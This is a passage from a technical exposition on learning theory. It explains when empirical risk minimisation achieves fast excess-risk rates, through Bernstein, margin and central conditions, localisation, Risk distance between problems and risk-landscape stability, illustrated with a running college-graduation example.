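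with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem also counts every multiple t·g, for t between 0 and 1, as a loss difference. With these multiples included, Rad_n(ρ)/ρ cannot increase as ρ grows. Since ρ²/ρ does increase, the inequality holds at every radius above ρ_n once it holds there.

For a single competitor to h*, Rad_n(ρ) is about ρ/√n. Setting this equal to ρ² gives ρ_n² = 1/n. For d dimensions, Rad_n(ρ) is about ρ·√(d/n), so ρ_n² = d/n, as before.

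If log N(ε) grows like ε^(-p) with p < 2, the chaining integral now runs only up to ρ, and Rad_n(ρ) is of order ρ^(1−p/2)/√n. Setting this equal to ρ² gives

ρ_n² = n^(-2/(2+p))

Increasing functions of one score have p = 1. If the college fits such a function with squared loss, its excess risk is of order n^(-2/3), or 0.0001 for a million students, while the uniform deviation is of order 0.001. (The rates for other classes follow in the same way.)

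As p approaches 2, this rate approaches n^(-1/2) even though β = 1, so small variance near h* is not enough for a fast rate if too many predictors lie there. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) draws the same distinction for squared loss. A rate of 1/n is always possible for finite-dimensional classes, but n^(-1/2) is unavoidable for some non-parametric classes when the best achievable risk is above zero.

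### Little noise, or little noise near the boundary

The simplest case in which the Bernstein condition holds is a realizable problem, where h* has zero loss. If all losses also lie between 0 and 1, then (ℓ_h − ℓ_h*)² = ℓ_h² ≤ ℓ_h, and taking expectations gives the condition with β = 1 and K = 1. According to van Erven and colleagues, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a rate of 1/n for realizable problems and n^(-1/2) otherwise in their 1974 book.

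Between these cases, the bound depends on the best achievable risk, B(P). For convex objectives whose slope changes gradually, *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* bounds the excess risk of a stochastic optimisation method by a constant times 1/n + √(B(P)/n), ignoring factors for the objective's smoothness and domain size. At n = 10,000, this expression is 0.0001 when B(P) = 0, 0.0011 when B(P) = 0.01 and 0.0051 when B(P) = 0.25. For any positive B(P), the second term dominates once n is large enough, so the bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

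A learned classifier can improve fast even with a lot of noise, provided the noise is not concentrated where predictors are hard to tell apart. In the earlier example where chance flips each outcome with probability 0.1, a rule that disagrees with the true line on a share u of students has an excess risk of 0.8u. Its loss differs from the line's by 1 on those students and by 0 on all others, so the expected squared difference is u. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with β = 1 and K = 1/0.8 = 1.25. With a flip probability of 0.49, β is still 1, but K is 50.

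The Mammen–Tsybakov margin condition covers noise that varies from student to student. Let q(x) be the chance that a student with scores x graduates. The condition with margin exponent α requires that, for every t > 0, the share of students with |q(x) − ½| ≤ t is at most a constant times t^α. It also requires H to contain the rule that predicts graduation exactly when q(x) ≥ ½, which has the lowest possible error rate.

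Now suppose a rule disagrees with the best one on a share u of students. Each of these students adds 2·|q(x) − ½| to the excess risk. Choose t so that at most u/2 of all students have a chance within t of one half, which makes t proportional to u^(1/α). At least u/2 of students then add 2t or more each, so the excess risk is at least u·t, which is of order u^((1+α)/α). Solving for u gives

β = α/(1 + α)

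and the rate (d/n)^(1/(2−β)) becomes n^(-(1+α)/(2+α)) for fixed d.

The two rates for thresholds on a single score follow from this formula. When the chance of graduating crosses one half with a positive slope, the share of students whose chance is within t of one half is proportional to t, so α = 1, β = ½ and the rate is n^(-2/3). When the chance jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, no student's chance is within 0.1 of one half, so α can be as large as we like and the rate is 1/n. If the curve is nearly flat where it crosses one half, like x³ near x = 0, then α = 1/3 and the rate is only n^(-4/7).

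### Curvature and convexity

With squared loss, fast rates don't require low noise. Suppose predictions and responses lie between 0 and 1, and let m(x) be the mean response at x. The risk of h is the unavoidable variance of the responses plus the mean squared distance from h to m. Minimising the risk therefore means finding the predictor in H closest to m.

If H is convex, it contains every weighted average of two of its members. From h*, the direction towards any other h in H then makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction towards m, because otherwise a small step towards h would get closer to m. By the law of cosines, the excess risk of h is at least the mean squared difference between h and h*. The difference in squared loss is

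(h − y)² − (h* − y)² = (h − h*)(h + h* − 2y)

The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the expected squared loss difference is at most four times the excess risk. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with β = 1 and K = 4 for every distribution on this range. As *Deep learning* (2021) points out, m need not be in H, and the same argument works for other strongly convex losses.

Averaging over the data can give curvature to a loss that has none. The pinball loss, used to estimate quantiles, is two straight lines that meet at a kink. For the median, it is half the absolute error. *Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2026) expands the expected loss around the true quantile. An error of e in the estimated quantile at x adds approximately ½·f·e² to the risk, where f is the density of the response at that quantile. The loss changes by at most |e|, so near the true quantile the Bernstein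 condition holds with β = 1 and K of about 2/f, if f is bounded away from zero. Where responses near the quantile are rare, K is large and it takes more data before the fast rate appears.

### Near-ties between distant predictors

Without convexity, two predictors can have almost the same risk but very different losses on individual students. Suppose the college must predict the same value, 0 or 1, for every student, with squared loss, and a share ½ + γ of students graduate. Predicting 1 is better, and predicting 0 has an excess risk of 2γ. But the two losses differ by 1 on every student, so the expected squared difference is 1 however small γ is. The Bernstein condition with β = 1 then requires K to be at least 1/(2γ).

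For the worst γ, which is again of order 1/√n, the expected excess risk of ERM is about 0.17/√n, or 0.0017 at n = 10,000. If the college can instead predict any constant between 0 and 1, H is convex and ERM predicts the share of graduates in the sample. Its expected excess risk is then at most 0.25/n, or 0.000025 for the same n.

The margin condition does not prevent near-ties if the best rule of any kind is outside H. In Mohammadi and van de Geer's example of a middle band and a single threshold, suppose the chance of graduating is 70% in the band and 30% outside it. No student has a chance near one half, but the two distant thresholds still tie if as many students score above the band as in it. A slight change in the distribution can create or break such a tie, so a problem with a fast rate can be close to one without a fast rate.

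For bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues show that only near-ties can prevent some improvement on the trivial condition. A generalised Bernstein condition, which allows any function that goes to zero in place of K·r^β, holds for a given distribution exactly when h* is essentially unique, meaning that the variance of the loss difference from h* goes to zero for every sequence of predictors whose risks approach B(P). A fast rate may not require uniqueness, since choosing either of two exactly tied predictors does not increase the risk. Van Erven and colleagues mention a version of the condition by Koltchinskii that allows several minimisers.

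A learner can also avoid near-ties by predicting outside H. Audibert's star algorithm first finds ĥ by ERM, then minimises the empirical risk again over all weighted averages of ĥ with one other member of H. If H contains only the predictions 0 and 1, the second step searches every constant between them and chooses the share of 1s in the sample. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (Vijaykumar, 2021) uses this algorithm to extend many bounds for convex classes to non-convex ones, for a broad family of curved losses that includes the logistic loss.

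Lecué proves in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* that, for a finite set of M classifiers, the best possible rate for matching the best one is either √(log M/n) or (log M)/n, depending on how convex the loss is. With M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the two rates are 0.026 and 0.0007. For losses that are somewhat more than convex, empirical risk minimization (ERM) over binary classifiers does not achieve the optimal rate, with or without a penalty and even under the margin condition. A weighted average of the classifiers does achieve it, with weights that decrease exponentially with their losses.

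The Bernstein condition describes the problem and not the learner, so it cannot capture this advantage. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) replaces it with a geometric condition on the estimator. The resulting bounds cover learners that predict outside H, and for ERM over a convex class they are at least as sharp as the classical ones. But predicting outside H does not always improve the rate. Van Erven and colleagues show that if the losses are bounded and h* is also the best predictor in the convex hull of H, a condition that gives learners outside H a rate of 1/n gives ERM the same rate.

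### The central condition

Van Erven and colleagues connect these results through the central condition, which requires a number s > 0 such that, for every h in H,

E exp(s·(ℓ_h* − ℓ_h)) ≤ 1

The expectation is large if h often beats h* by a wide margin, so the condition limits how misleading a sample can be.

We can work this out for the line whose outcomes chance flips with probability 0.1. If a rule disagrees with the line on a share u of students, the line is wrong on 10% of those students and right on 90%. The expectation is therefore

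1 − u + u·(0.1·e^s + 0.9·e^(-s))

This expectation is at most 1 for every s up to log 9 ≈ 2.2. At half that value, e^s = 3 and the expectation is 1 − 0.4u. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the rule makes no more mistakes than the line on n independent students is at most (1 − 0.4u)^n. Since the rule's excess risk is r = 0.8u, this probability is at most exp(−nr/2).

Suppose H contains the line and 999 other rules. By the union bound, with 95% confidence the rule ERM picks has an excess risk of at most 2·log(20,000)/n, which is 0.002 at n = 10,000. The bound 2Δ_n gives 0.046.

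For any finite set of N predictors with losses between 0 and 1, van Erven and colleagues prove that the excess risk of ERM is at most

5·max(1, 1/s)·(log N + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example this gives 0.005. But if chance flips outcomes with probability 0.49, the largest possible s is 0.04 and the bound is 0.12, which is worse than 2Δ_n at this sample size. The fast bound becomes smaller than the slow one only at about 70,000 students.

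For bounded losses, the central condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with β = 1, up to constants. A smaller β corresponds to a weaker version in which, for every ε > 0, the expectation may be as large as e^(sε), with s proportional to ε^(1−β). Van Erven and colleagues show that most known conditions for fast rates are special cases of the central condition or of a close relative, stochastic mixability, which allows predictions outside H. These special cases include mixability and exponential concavity, two conditions from online learning, where a learner makes predictions one after another and the data need not come from a distribution.

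#### Unbounded losses

When losses are unbounded, the central condition can hold even though the Bernstein condition fails. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the predictors are all constants c, and the loss is half the squared error. ERM predicts the sample mean, which has an expected excess risk of 1/(2n). The constant c has an excess risk of c²/2, and the expected square of its loss difference from h* is c² + c⁴/4. The expected square divided by the excess risk grows without limit as c moves away from 0, so the Bernstein condition with β = 1 fails for every K. The failure comes from constants far from 0, which ERM easily avoids. The central condition holds with s = 1 because predictors much worse than h* do not violate it.

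The Bernstein condition can also hold when the central condition fails. In another example from van Erven and colleagues, the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1, but the tails of the response decay only polynomially, so the exponential in the central condition has an infinite expectation.

Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, obtain the same rates for heavy-tailed losses as for bounded ones by adding a witness condition. It requires that if a predictor is worse than h*, a training example has a non-negligible probability of showing this. Suppose a predictor has the same losses as h* except for an extra loss of one million on one student in a million. Its excess risk is 1, but a sample of 10,000 students has only about a 1% chance of including such a student. The witness condition rules out this case, which no condition on typical losses would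 reveal.

### Approximate and sequential versions

Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set, since the average of two networks generally requires a larger network. Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, prove a weaker form of the Bernstein condition for squared loss over such sets. They apply it to flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to realistic data. Let a be the mean squared distance between the best network in the set and the true mean response m. For any network h with excess risk r, they show that

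E|h − h*|² ≤ 2r + 4a

Without convexity, the angle at h* can be less than 90 degrees, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much this can weaken the bound. The college example, where the only two predictions are 0 and 1, shows that the extra term is necessary. When exactly half of the students graduate, r = 0 and a = ¼, and both sides of the bound equal 1.

If training finds the exact minimiser, the excess risk is then at most of order P/n + a, where P is the number of parameters, ignoring logarithms and the steepness of the loss. The bound falls like 1/n until it reaches a floor of order a, which more data does not lower. Constants aside, the bound improves on √(P/n) only while a is below √(P/n).

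Sahoo and colleagues also trained networks on data in 2, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. With the straight-path variant of flow matching, the excess error fell at a rate close to 1/n in all four cases. With two other variants, it fell slightly more slowly in higher dimensions, which a positive floor might explain. The networks used activation functions that the theorem does not cover, so the experiment supports the predicted rate but does not test the theorem.

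*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) extends the Bernstein condition to learners whose earlier choices affect later data. Each round has two possible observations, and a fair coin toss determines which one the learner sees. The learner generalises well if its state reveals little about the tosses. Suppose it reveals a total of ten nats of information over n = 10,000 rounds (one coin toss carries about 0.69 nats). With losses between 0 and 1, the basic bound on the gap between seen and unseen losses is 2·√(2·10/n) ≈ 0.09. Under a Bernstein condition with constant 1, the information term is proportional to the information per round rather than its square root. If the learner also does no worse than its comparator on the observations it saw, its excess risk on the unseen ones is at most 10·10/n = 0.01.

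### Conditions that the college cannot check

To work out in advance how many students it needs, a college would have to know β and K, which depend on h* and the data distribution. It may not be able to estimate them from the sample. In the example with two predictions, a share of graduates slightly above one half and a share slightly below it produce nearly the same samples if both differ from one half by much less than 1/√n, so no test can reliably determine which prediction is better or how large K is. The margin exponent depends on students whose chances of graduating are arbitrarily close to one half, and a finite sample contains few of them.

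This objection does not apply to squared loss over a convex class, where the range of the data determines K. In other cases, the college can still benefit from a fast rate without knowing β or K, because ERM doesn't use them. If the conditions hold, the excess risk falls at the faster rate whether or not anyone knows that they hold.

Some other methods do require knowing β. For example, a generalised Bayesian learner gives each predictor a weight proportional to its prior weight times exp(−s·L), where L is the predictor's total loss on the sample. For classes of low complexity, Grünwald and Mehta obtain the rate n^(-1/(2−β)), up to logarithms, by setting s proportional to n^(-(1−β)/(2−β)). At n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, s is about 0.01 for β = 0, 0.05 for β = ½ and 1 for β = 1.

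*Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) studies algorithms that avoid this choice. They have guarantees for every sequence of data, and they adapt to β when the data come from a distribution that satisfies a Bernstein condition. The college can therefore get the faster rate without knowing β, but it cannot use that rate to certify its excess risk unless it has another reason to believe the condition holds.

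## If two problems are close, do they share minima, risk landscapes and rates?

Two problems on opposite sides of a near-tie produce almost the same data and are close in Risk distance. When the Risk distance is small, matched predictors have similar risks, but the best predictor, the shape of the risk function and the speed of learning can still differ a lot unless further conditions hold.

### Risks carry over with an error of twice the distance

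Mémoli and colleagues prove that the best achievable risks of two problems, B(P) and B(P′), differ by at most d_R(P, P′). For losses between 0 and 1, the triangle inequality gives a short proof. Let T be a trivial problem with one record and one predictor, whose loss is always 1. P can be matched with T in only one way, and the mismatch is largest for the best predictor in P, so d_R(P, T) = 1 − B(P). For example, a college whose best rule has an error rate of 0.2 is at distance 0.8 from T. The distances from P and P′ to T differ by at most d_R(P, P′), so B(P) and B(P′) do too.

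Near-optimal predictors also carry over. Take a coupling and a correspondence that achieve the Risk distance (or come as close to it as we like), and suppose they pair h in P with h′ in P′. The risks of h and h′ then differ by at most d_R. If h has excess risk δ,

R′(h′) ≤ R(h) + d_R = B(P) + δ + d_R ≤ B(P′) + δ + 2·d_R

Suppose the college studies a simplified problem at distance 0.02 from the real one and finds a rule within 0.001 of the best. The paired rule in the real problem is then within 0.041 of the best. Solving the simplified problem perfectly would only improve this guarantee to 0.04.

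The matching may pair a rule with a different one. In the earlier example where it swaps "everyone graduates" with "nobody graduates", the Risk distance is zero, but a college that applied the sample's best rule unchanged would have an excess risk of 0.1. So the useful bounds in practice are the ones that pair each predictor with itself.

Mémoli and colleagues prove such bounds for noise, changes in the loss function and biased sampling. Suppose 3% of students leave before the college records anything about them. The problem for the remaining students is within 0.03 of the full problem, so the best rule for them is within 0.06 of the best rule for everyone. (A direct calculation gives 0.03 here, because the missing students can add at most 0.03 to the difference between two rules' error rates.)

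### Rademacher complexity is stable only for large samples

Rademacher complexity can differ greatly between two close problems. Mémoli and colleagues give an example with m equally likely inputs, where every response is 0 and each rule predicts 1 on exactly one input. Every rule has risk 1/m, so the distance between this problem and a trivial problem with no loss is also 1/m, which goes to zero as m grows.

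Mémoli and colleagues define Rademacher complexity without the absolute value. At sample size 1, we draw one record and a random sign. If the sign is +1, some rule has loss 1 on the record, so the supremum of the signed loss is 1. If the sign is −1, some rule has loss 0, so the supremum is 0. The complexity is therefore ½ for every m ≥ 2, while for the trivial problem it is 0.

The difference shrinks as the sample grows. If m is much larger than the sample size k, the k records almost certainly have different inputs, so each rule errs on at most one of them. The supremum is then 1/k unless all the signs are negative, so the complexity is about 1/k.

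For any two problems, Mémoli and colleagues prove that

|Rad_k(P) − Rad_k(P′)| ≤ d_R(P, P′) + 2·Rad_k(F)

where F is the set of all functions |ℓ_h − ℓ′_h′|, with h from P and h′ from P′. If the losses are bounded and F has the Glivenko–Cantelli property for every distribution, the last term vanishes as k grows, and in the limit the complexities differ by at most d_R.

This limit is informative mainly when at least one complexity does not go to zero. Both go to zero if the losses in both problems have the Glivenko–Cantelli property. For an example where one does not, suppose H can produce every pattern of zeros and ones as losses, and compare that problem with one whose loss is always ½. The complexities are ½ and 0 for every k, the Risk distance is ½, and F contains only the constant ½, which has complexity 0, so the inequality holds with equality.

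### A small change can destroy a fast rate

Suppose the college must choose between two prediction rules, "everyone graduates" and "nobody graduates", and 55% of students graduate. The rules have error rates of 0.45 and 0.55, a gap of 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, ERM on a sample of n = 1,000 students picks the worse rule with probability at most exp(−1,000 × 0.1²/2) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

If 4.5% of the probability mass moves from graduates to non-graduates, 50.5% graduate. The Risk distance between the two problems is 0.045, but the gap falls to 0.01 and the bound becomes exp(−0.05) = 0.95, which is useless. The true probability of picking the worse rule also rises, from below 0.1% to about 38%. The college would need 100,000 students to bring the bound back to exp(−5).

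The expected excess risk rises about fiftyfold, from 0.00007 to 0.0038, but both values are far smaller than the Risk distance d_R. A bound on d_R controls risks only to within about d_R, whereas a convergence rate describes excess risks that eventually fall below any fixed distance.

*Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm* (Mendelson, 2008) shows that near-ties slow ERM even when the responses contain no noise. Suppose the response is 1 for students with above-median scores and λ for the rest, and the college must predict 0 for everyone or 1 for everyone, with squared loss. At λ = 0 the predictions tie. For positive λ, predicting 1 has lower risk by exactly λ, and the problem is within λ of the tied problem in Risk distance.

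For any fixed λ, the probability that ERM chooses wrongly falls exponentially as n grows. But if λ = 1/√n, the mean and standard deviation of the average difference in loss on the sample are both about 1/√n. ERM then chooses wrongly about 16% of the time, and its expected excess risk is about 0.16/√n.

Mendelson proves that this happens generally. Suppose a suitably small set of predictors has two best approximations to some target, and the family of possible targets is convex and contains the predictors. Then ERM's worst-case excess risk over the family is at least of order n^(-1/2). The target that causes the slow rate changes with n. For squared loss, targets that stay a fixed distance from all targets with more than one best approximation satisfy a Bernstein condition with β = 1 and a common constant.

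Mémoli and colleagues ask whether fast convergence is stable "under appropriate structural assumptions on the problems", and leave the question open. The examples above show that it is not stable without such assumptions. Convexity can help, because for squared loss on a bounded range and a convex H, the Bernstein condition holds however the data change within that range.

Changing H can still change the rate. Suppose the college predicts one constant for all students, and we replace the interval [0, 1] of allowed predictions with the grid 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. This moves the problem by at most 0.01. When the share of graduates is almost halfway between two neighbouring grid values near one half, those two values have nearly the same risk. The worst-case excess risk, which was at most 0.25/n, becomes about 0.0017/√n for large n. With a million students, it is about seven times as large as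 before, though still only 0.0000017.

### How fast the minimiser converges

If the risk rises steadily away from its minimum, a nearby problem cannot have a distant minimiser. Suppose a parameter θ describes each predictor, the best value is θ₀, and

R(θ) ≥ R(θ₀) + ν·|θ − θ₀|²

for some ν > 0. If we pair each predictor with itself and the mismatch is at most ε, the minimiser of the other problem has an excess risk of at most 2ε in P. It is therefore within √(2ε/ν) of θ₀. For ε = 0.01 and ν = 1, this distance is 0.14.

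Applying the same argument to ERM, with ε of order n^(-1/2), gives a rate of only n^(-1/4). Duchi (2017), in *Rates of Convergence by Moduli of Continuity*, gets a better rate by comparing the growth of the risk with the sampling noise near θ₀. Let the noise within distance t be the largest error in R_n(θ) − R_n(θ₀) over all θ that close to θ₀, and suppose its expected value is at most σ·t^α/√n. ERM can only end up at distance t if the noise there is large enough to cancel the growth in risk. Setting ν = 1 and balancing the two gives

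t² = σ·t^α/√n, so t = (σ²/n)^(1/(2(2−α)))

To make this rigorous, Duchi divides the parameters into shells around θ₀, each twice as wide as the last. From one shell to the next, the excess risk grows by a factor of 4, while the expected noise grows by a factor of only 2^α. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that ERM lands in each shell, and for α < 2 these probabilities fall geometrically. The proof assumes that ERM converges to θ₀ at some unspecified speed, which rules out distant parameters with equally low risk.

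The exponent α depends on how the loss changes with θ. If moving θ by t changes every record's loss by at most a fixed multiple of t, the standard deviation of the change is proportional to t, so α = 1 and the minimiser converges at rate n^(-1/2). If it instead changes the loss by 1 for a fraction t of the records, the standard deviation is √t, so α = ½ and the rate is n^(-1/3).

*Applications of Uniform Convergence*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, also covers risk that grows like t^κ with κ > α. The balance then gives t = n^(-1/(2(κ−α))).

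| Growth of the risk | Noise, times √n | Minimiser | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| t² | t | n^(-1/2) | 1/n |
| t² | √t | n^(-1/3) | n^(-2/3) |
| t | √t | 1/n | 1/n |
| t⁴ | t | n^(-1/6) | n^(-2/3) |
| t⁴ | √t | n^(-1/7) | n^(-4/7) |

The second and third rows are the college's two threshold problems, with a smooth crossing and with a jump. The last row describes a chance of graduating that is nearly flat where it crosses one half, like x³ near zero. Mohammadi and van de Geer prove this range of rates for a single threshold. Ignoring constants, a million students in the last row would locate the threshold only to within about 0.14, but the excess risk would be about 0.0004, because a flat risk makes the minimiser hard to find and also keeps the excess risk from a misplaced threshold small.

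#### Cube-root problems

Kim and Pollard (1990) developed a general theory of the n^(-1/3) case in *Cube Root Asymptotics*. It covers several statistics that look unrelated to classification, including the maximum likelihood estimate of a density that only falls or only rises, and least median of squares, a regression method that minimises the median squared error so that outliers have little effect. The theory gives the limiting distribution of the minimiser as well as its rate of convergence.

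For a single threshold with a smooth crossing, let g be the density of scores at the best threshold a*, and let f be the slope of the chance of graduating there. Moving the threshold by t increases the risk by about f·g·t², and the sampling noise in the comparison has a variance of g·|t|/n. In the limit, the noise follows a Brownian path, and the learned threshold is where the path plus the parabola is lowest. The known distribution of that point implies that, in 95% of large samples, the learned threshold is within about

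(n·f²·g)^(-1/3)

of a*. With f = g = 1, this is 0.1 for a thousand students and 0.01 for a million.

Merkl and Mohammadi (2007), in *Optimal Third Root Asymptotic Bounds in the Statistical Estimation of Thresholds*, prove that no estimator has a faster worst-case rate than ERM over distributions whose densities are continuously differentiable and cross once, at a non-zero angle. This holds even if the college already knows the densities and their slopes to within any fixed margin of error.

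We can see why by changing the chance of graduating in a window of width w around a*. To shift the crossing point by about w, we have to change the chance by order w for a share w of the students. Each student provides information of order w × w² = w³ about this change, so the college can detect it only when n·w³ is at least of order 1, that is, when w is at least of order n^(-1/3). The same change moves the problem by only about w² in Risk distance, so the crossing point shifts by about the square root of the Risk distance, which matches the general bound √(2ε/ν).

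### Which basins survive

Many learners start with some predictor in H and make small changes that lower the risk, so they can stop at a local minimum. The Risk distance doesn't control where such minima lie, because its correspondences can match neighbouring predictors in one problem with distant predictors in the other.

Mémoli and colleagues illustrate this with scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and a response that is always 0. H contains the rules that predict 1 either below or above a threshold. These rules form a circle, along which the region where the rule predicts 1 grows from the left until it covers the whole interval, then shrinks towards the right until it is empty. The risk rises from 0 to 1 as the region grows and falls back to 0 as it shrinks, so there is only one local minimum.

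A small variation on their example removes the rules that predict 1 below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.51. Each removed rule is within 0.005 of one that remains, so the Risk distance is at most 0.005. But a search that starts just above the gap and moves only downhill now stops at the threshold 0.51, where the risk is 0.51. To reach the best rule, it would have to climb to a risk of 1.

To exclude such cases, Mémoli and colleagues define the Connected Risk distance. It has the same formula as d_R but allows only correspondences in which, for any connected set of predictors in either problem, the pairs that involve those predictors also form a connected set. A correspondence therefore cannot cut the circle open. The Connected Risk distance is never smaller than d_R. Each predictor can still be paired with itself, so the bounds for noise, sampling bias and changes in the loss function also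 hold for the Connected Risk distance.

The Reeb graph summarizes a problem's risk landscape by shrinking each connected group of predictors with the same risk to a point. Each basin of the landscape becomes a downward branch whose length is the depth of the basin. Mémoli and colleagues prove that the Reeb graphs of two problems differ by at most the Connected Risk distance between the problems. To define the difference between two graphs, they consider pairs of continuous functions on a common space that have these graphs. Each pair has a maximum gap between its functions, and the difference is the smallest possible value of this gap over all such pairs.

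A basin deeper than twice the Connected Risk distance therefore has a counterpart in the other problem. In the example with the gap, the new basin runs from 0.51 to 1, so its depth is 0.49. The Connected Risk distance must be at least half of that, 0.245, although d_R is at most 0.005.

For an empirical problem, the uniform deviation Δ_n gives a better bound than either distance. P and P_n have the same predictors, so if both risks are continuous, we can use H as the common space. The largest gap between R and R_n is Δ_n, so the two Reeb graphs differ by at most Δ_n. In the earlier ten-dimensional regression problem with a million students, the Risk distance is more than six times the mean of Δ_n.

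When H is compact, basins of R deeper than 2Δ_n survive in R_n. Suppose the lowest point of a basin has risk b, and every way out passes through a risk of at least b + D. On the sample, that point has a risk of at most b + Δ_n, and the rim has a risk of at least b + D − Δ_n. If D > 2Δ_n, the rim is still higher than that point, so R_n has a local minimum inside the basin. The same argument with R and R_n swapped shows that any basin of R_n without a counterpart in R is at most 2Δ_n deep. With Δ_n = 0.01, the college can trust that a basin of R_n with depth 0.03 is real, but one with depth 0.015 may be noise.

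### Slopes and critical points

A small Δ_n doesn't limit the number of shallow basins, which can still trap a search. For example, adding the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000·θ) to a risk function changes its values by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 10 and can create about 1,600 local minima per unit of θ. To rule out such ripples, we need the slopes of R_n to converge as well.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, prove this for smooth losses with p parameters in a bounded region. They assume that the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on a random record have light tails, and that the Hessian changes gradually with the parameters. With high probability, the largest error in the gradient anywhere in the region is then at most a constant times

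√(p·log n/n)

and the same holds for the Hessian. For ten parameters and a million records, this is about 0.012, ignoring constants.

If the true risk is also strongly Morse, the critical points of R and R_n match one to one. Strongly Morse means that wherever the gradient of R is shorter than some ε, the risk curves up or down at a rate of at least η along every principal direction. The gradient must also be longer than ε on the boundary of the region.

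Once the gradient error is below ε, R_n has no critical points where the gradient of R is longer than ε. Everywhere else, the curvature is strong enough that each critical point of R corresponds to exactly one critical point of R_n. Minima correspond to minima, and saddle points to saddle points with the same number of downward directions. A gradient error of size e moves a critical point by about e/η, so with enough data the critical points of R_n all converge to those of R at the rate √(p·log n/n).

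Mei and colleagues apply this to a smooth version of the college's classification problem. The model predicts a probability s(⟨θ, x⟩) of graduation, where s is a smooth increasing function such as the logistic curve, and the loss is squared error. This loss is not convex in θ. But if the model is correct and the inputs have light tails and vary in all d directions, a sample of order d·log d is enough for R_n to have a single local minimum, which is also the global one. Gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches it from a wide range of starting points, and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on n or d.

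In another of their examples, a mixture of two equally common Gaussian groups, the empirical risk has two global minima that differ only in which group comes first. A landscape can therefore be well behaved without a unique global minimum, as long as its minima are isolated. But if the college accidentally enters the same score twice, only the sum of the two weights affects the risk. The minimisers then form a line along which the risk has zero curvature, so the matching theorem doesn't apply.

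The theorem also does not apply to a loss of 0 or 1, which has no gradient where it jumps. Mei and colleagues remark that smooth losses approximate such a loss well and make little difference in practice. But the smoothing does affect how fast the minimiser converges. Suppose we replace the jump at a threshold with a slope of width w. The gradient is then about 1/w for a share w of the students, so its variance is about 1/w and the error in the threshold is of order 1/√(w·n). For fixed w this is the usual n^(-1/2), but the constant grows as w shrinks. At w = n^(-1/3) the error is of order n^(-1/3), the same as without smoothing. A wider slope reduces the noise but can move the true minimiser away from the best threshold.

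## What rates are known for particular classes of problems?

Localisation and covering numbers give upper bounds on the excess risk of ERM. A lower bound shows that every learner has at least a given excess risk for some distribution in the class, so it limits how much another method could improve on ERM. For most standard classes the two bounds have the same order, so the best possible rate is known up to a constant.

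In the table, d is the VC dimension or the number of weights, B is the best achievable risk and σ² is the noise variance. The regression rows use squared loss and assume that H contains the true mean response, except in the last row. All entries omit constants.

| Class of problems | Best possible excess risk | Does ERM attain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, realizable | d/n | Some ERM rules lose a factor of log(n/d) |
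| Classification, agnostic | √(d/n) | Yes |
| Classification, best achievable risk B | √(B·d/n) + d/n | Loses √log(1/B) in the first term, up to log(n/d) in the second |
| Linear regression, d weights | σ²d/n | Yes, exactly |
| Linear regression, k of d weights non-zero | σ²k·log(d/k)/n | Yes, under conditions on the inputs |
| Smoothness s in D dimensions | n^(-2s/(2s+D)) | Yes if s > D/2; otherwise the general guarantee is n^(-s/D) |
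| Kernel with eigenvalues j^(-a), a > 1 | n^(-a/(a+1)) | Yes |
| Entropy exponent p > 2 | n^(-2/(2+p)) | Not always; the general guarantee is n^(-1/p) |
| Neural networks, P weights in L layers | Upper bound only: P·L/n plus approximation error | The bound is for ERM |

### Classification with a perfect rule

In a realizable problem, the risk of ERM is at most of order (d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound for all learners is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) traces to two papers from 1989. The factor log(n/d), which appears only in the upper bound, is about 8 for the college's lines, where d = 3 and n = 10,000.

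An artificial example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are 1,501 types of student, and each rule in H predicts that one type will drop out and all others will graduate. In fact everyone graduates, one type never occurs, and the other 1,500 are equally common. The rule that predicts dropout only for the absent type has zero risk, so the problem is realizable. The VC dimension of H is 1.

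A learner that must choose from H has to name one type as the absent one. A sample of 10,000 students misses about two of the common types by chance, and the learner cannot tell these from the type that is truly absent. If each type is equally likely to be the absent one, the learner names a wrong type about 55% of the time. When it does, its risk is 1/1,500 ≈ 0.0007, well above 1/n = 0.0001. More generally, a sample of n students typically misses at least one of about n/log n equally common types, which gives a risk of order log n/n.

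A learner that can return a predictor outside H avoids the problem by predicting that everyone graduates. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always returns a member of H. According to *Majority-of-Three* (2024), proper learners in general, not just ERM, fail to achieve the optimal bound.

#### Majority votes remove the logarithm

Hanneke's optimal learner takes a majority vote among many ERM rules, building on an idea of Hans Simon. Suppose two rules come from independent samples of m students each, and the first rule has risk e. The second sample contains about m·e students whom the first rule misclassifies, and the second rule classifies all of them correctly. Among all students the first rule misclassifies, the second rule's error rate is therefore of order d/(m·e), apart from a logarithm. The probability that both rules misclassify a new student is e times this rate, which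 is of order d/m whatever e is.

The remaining logarithm, log(m·e/d), is at most about log log(m/d), because e is at most about d·log(m/d)/m. Hanneke removed it by training the rules on overlapping subsamples, built recursively so that each group of rules is trained without some of the data that the other groups use.

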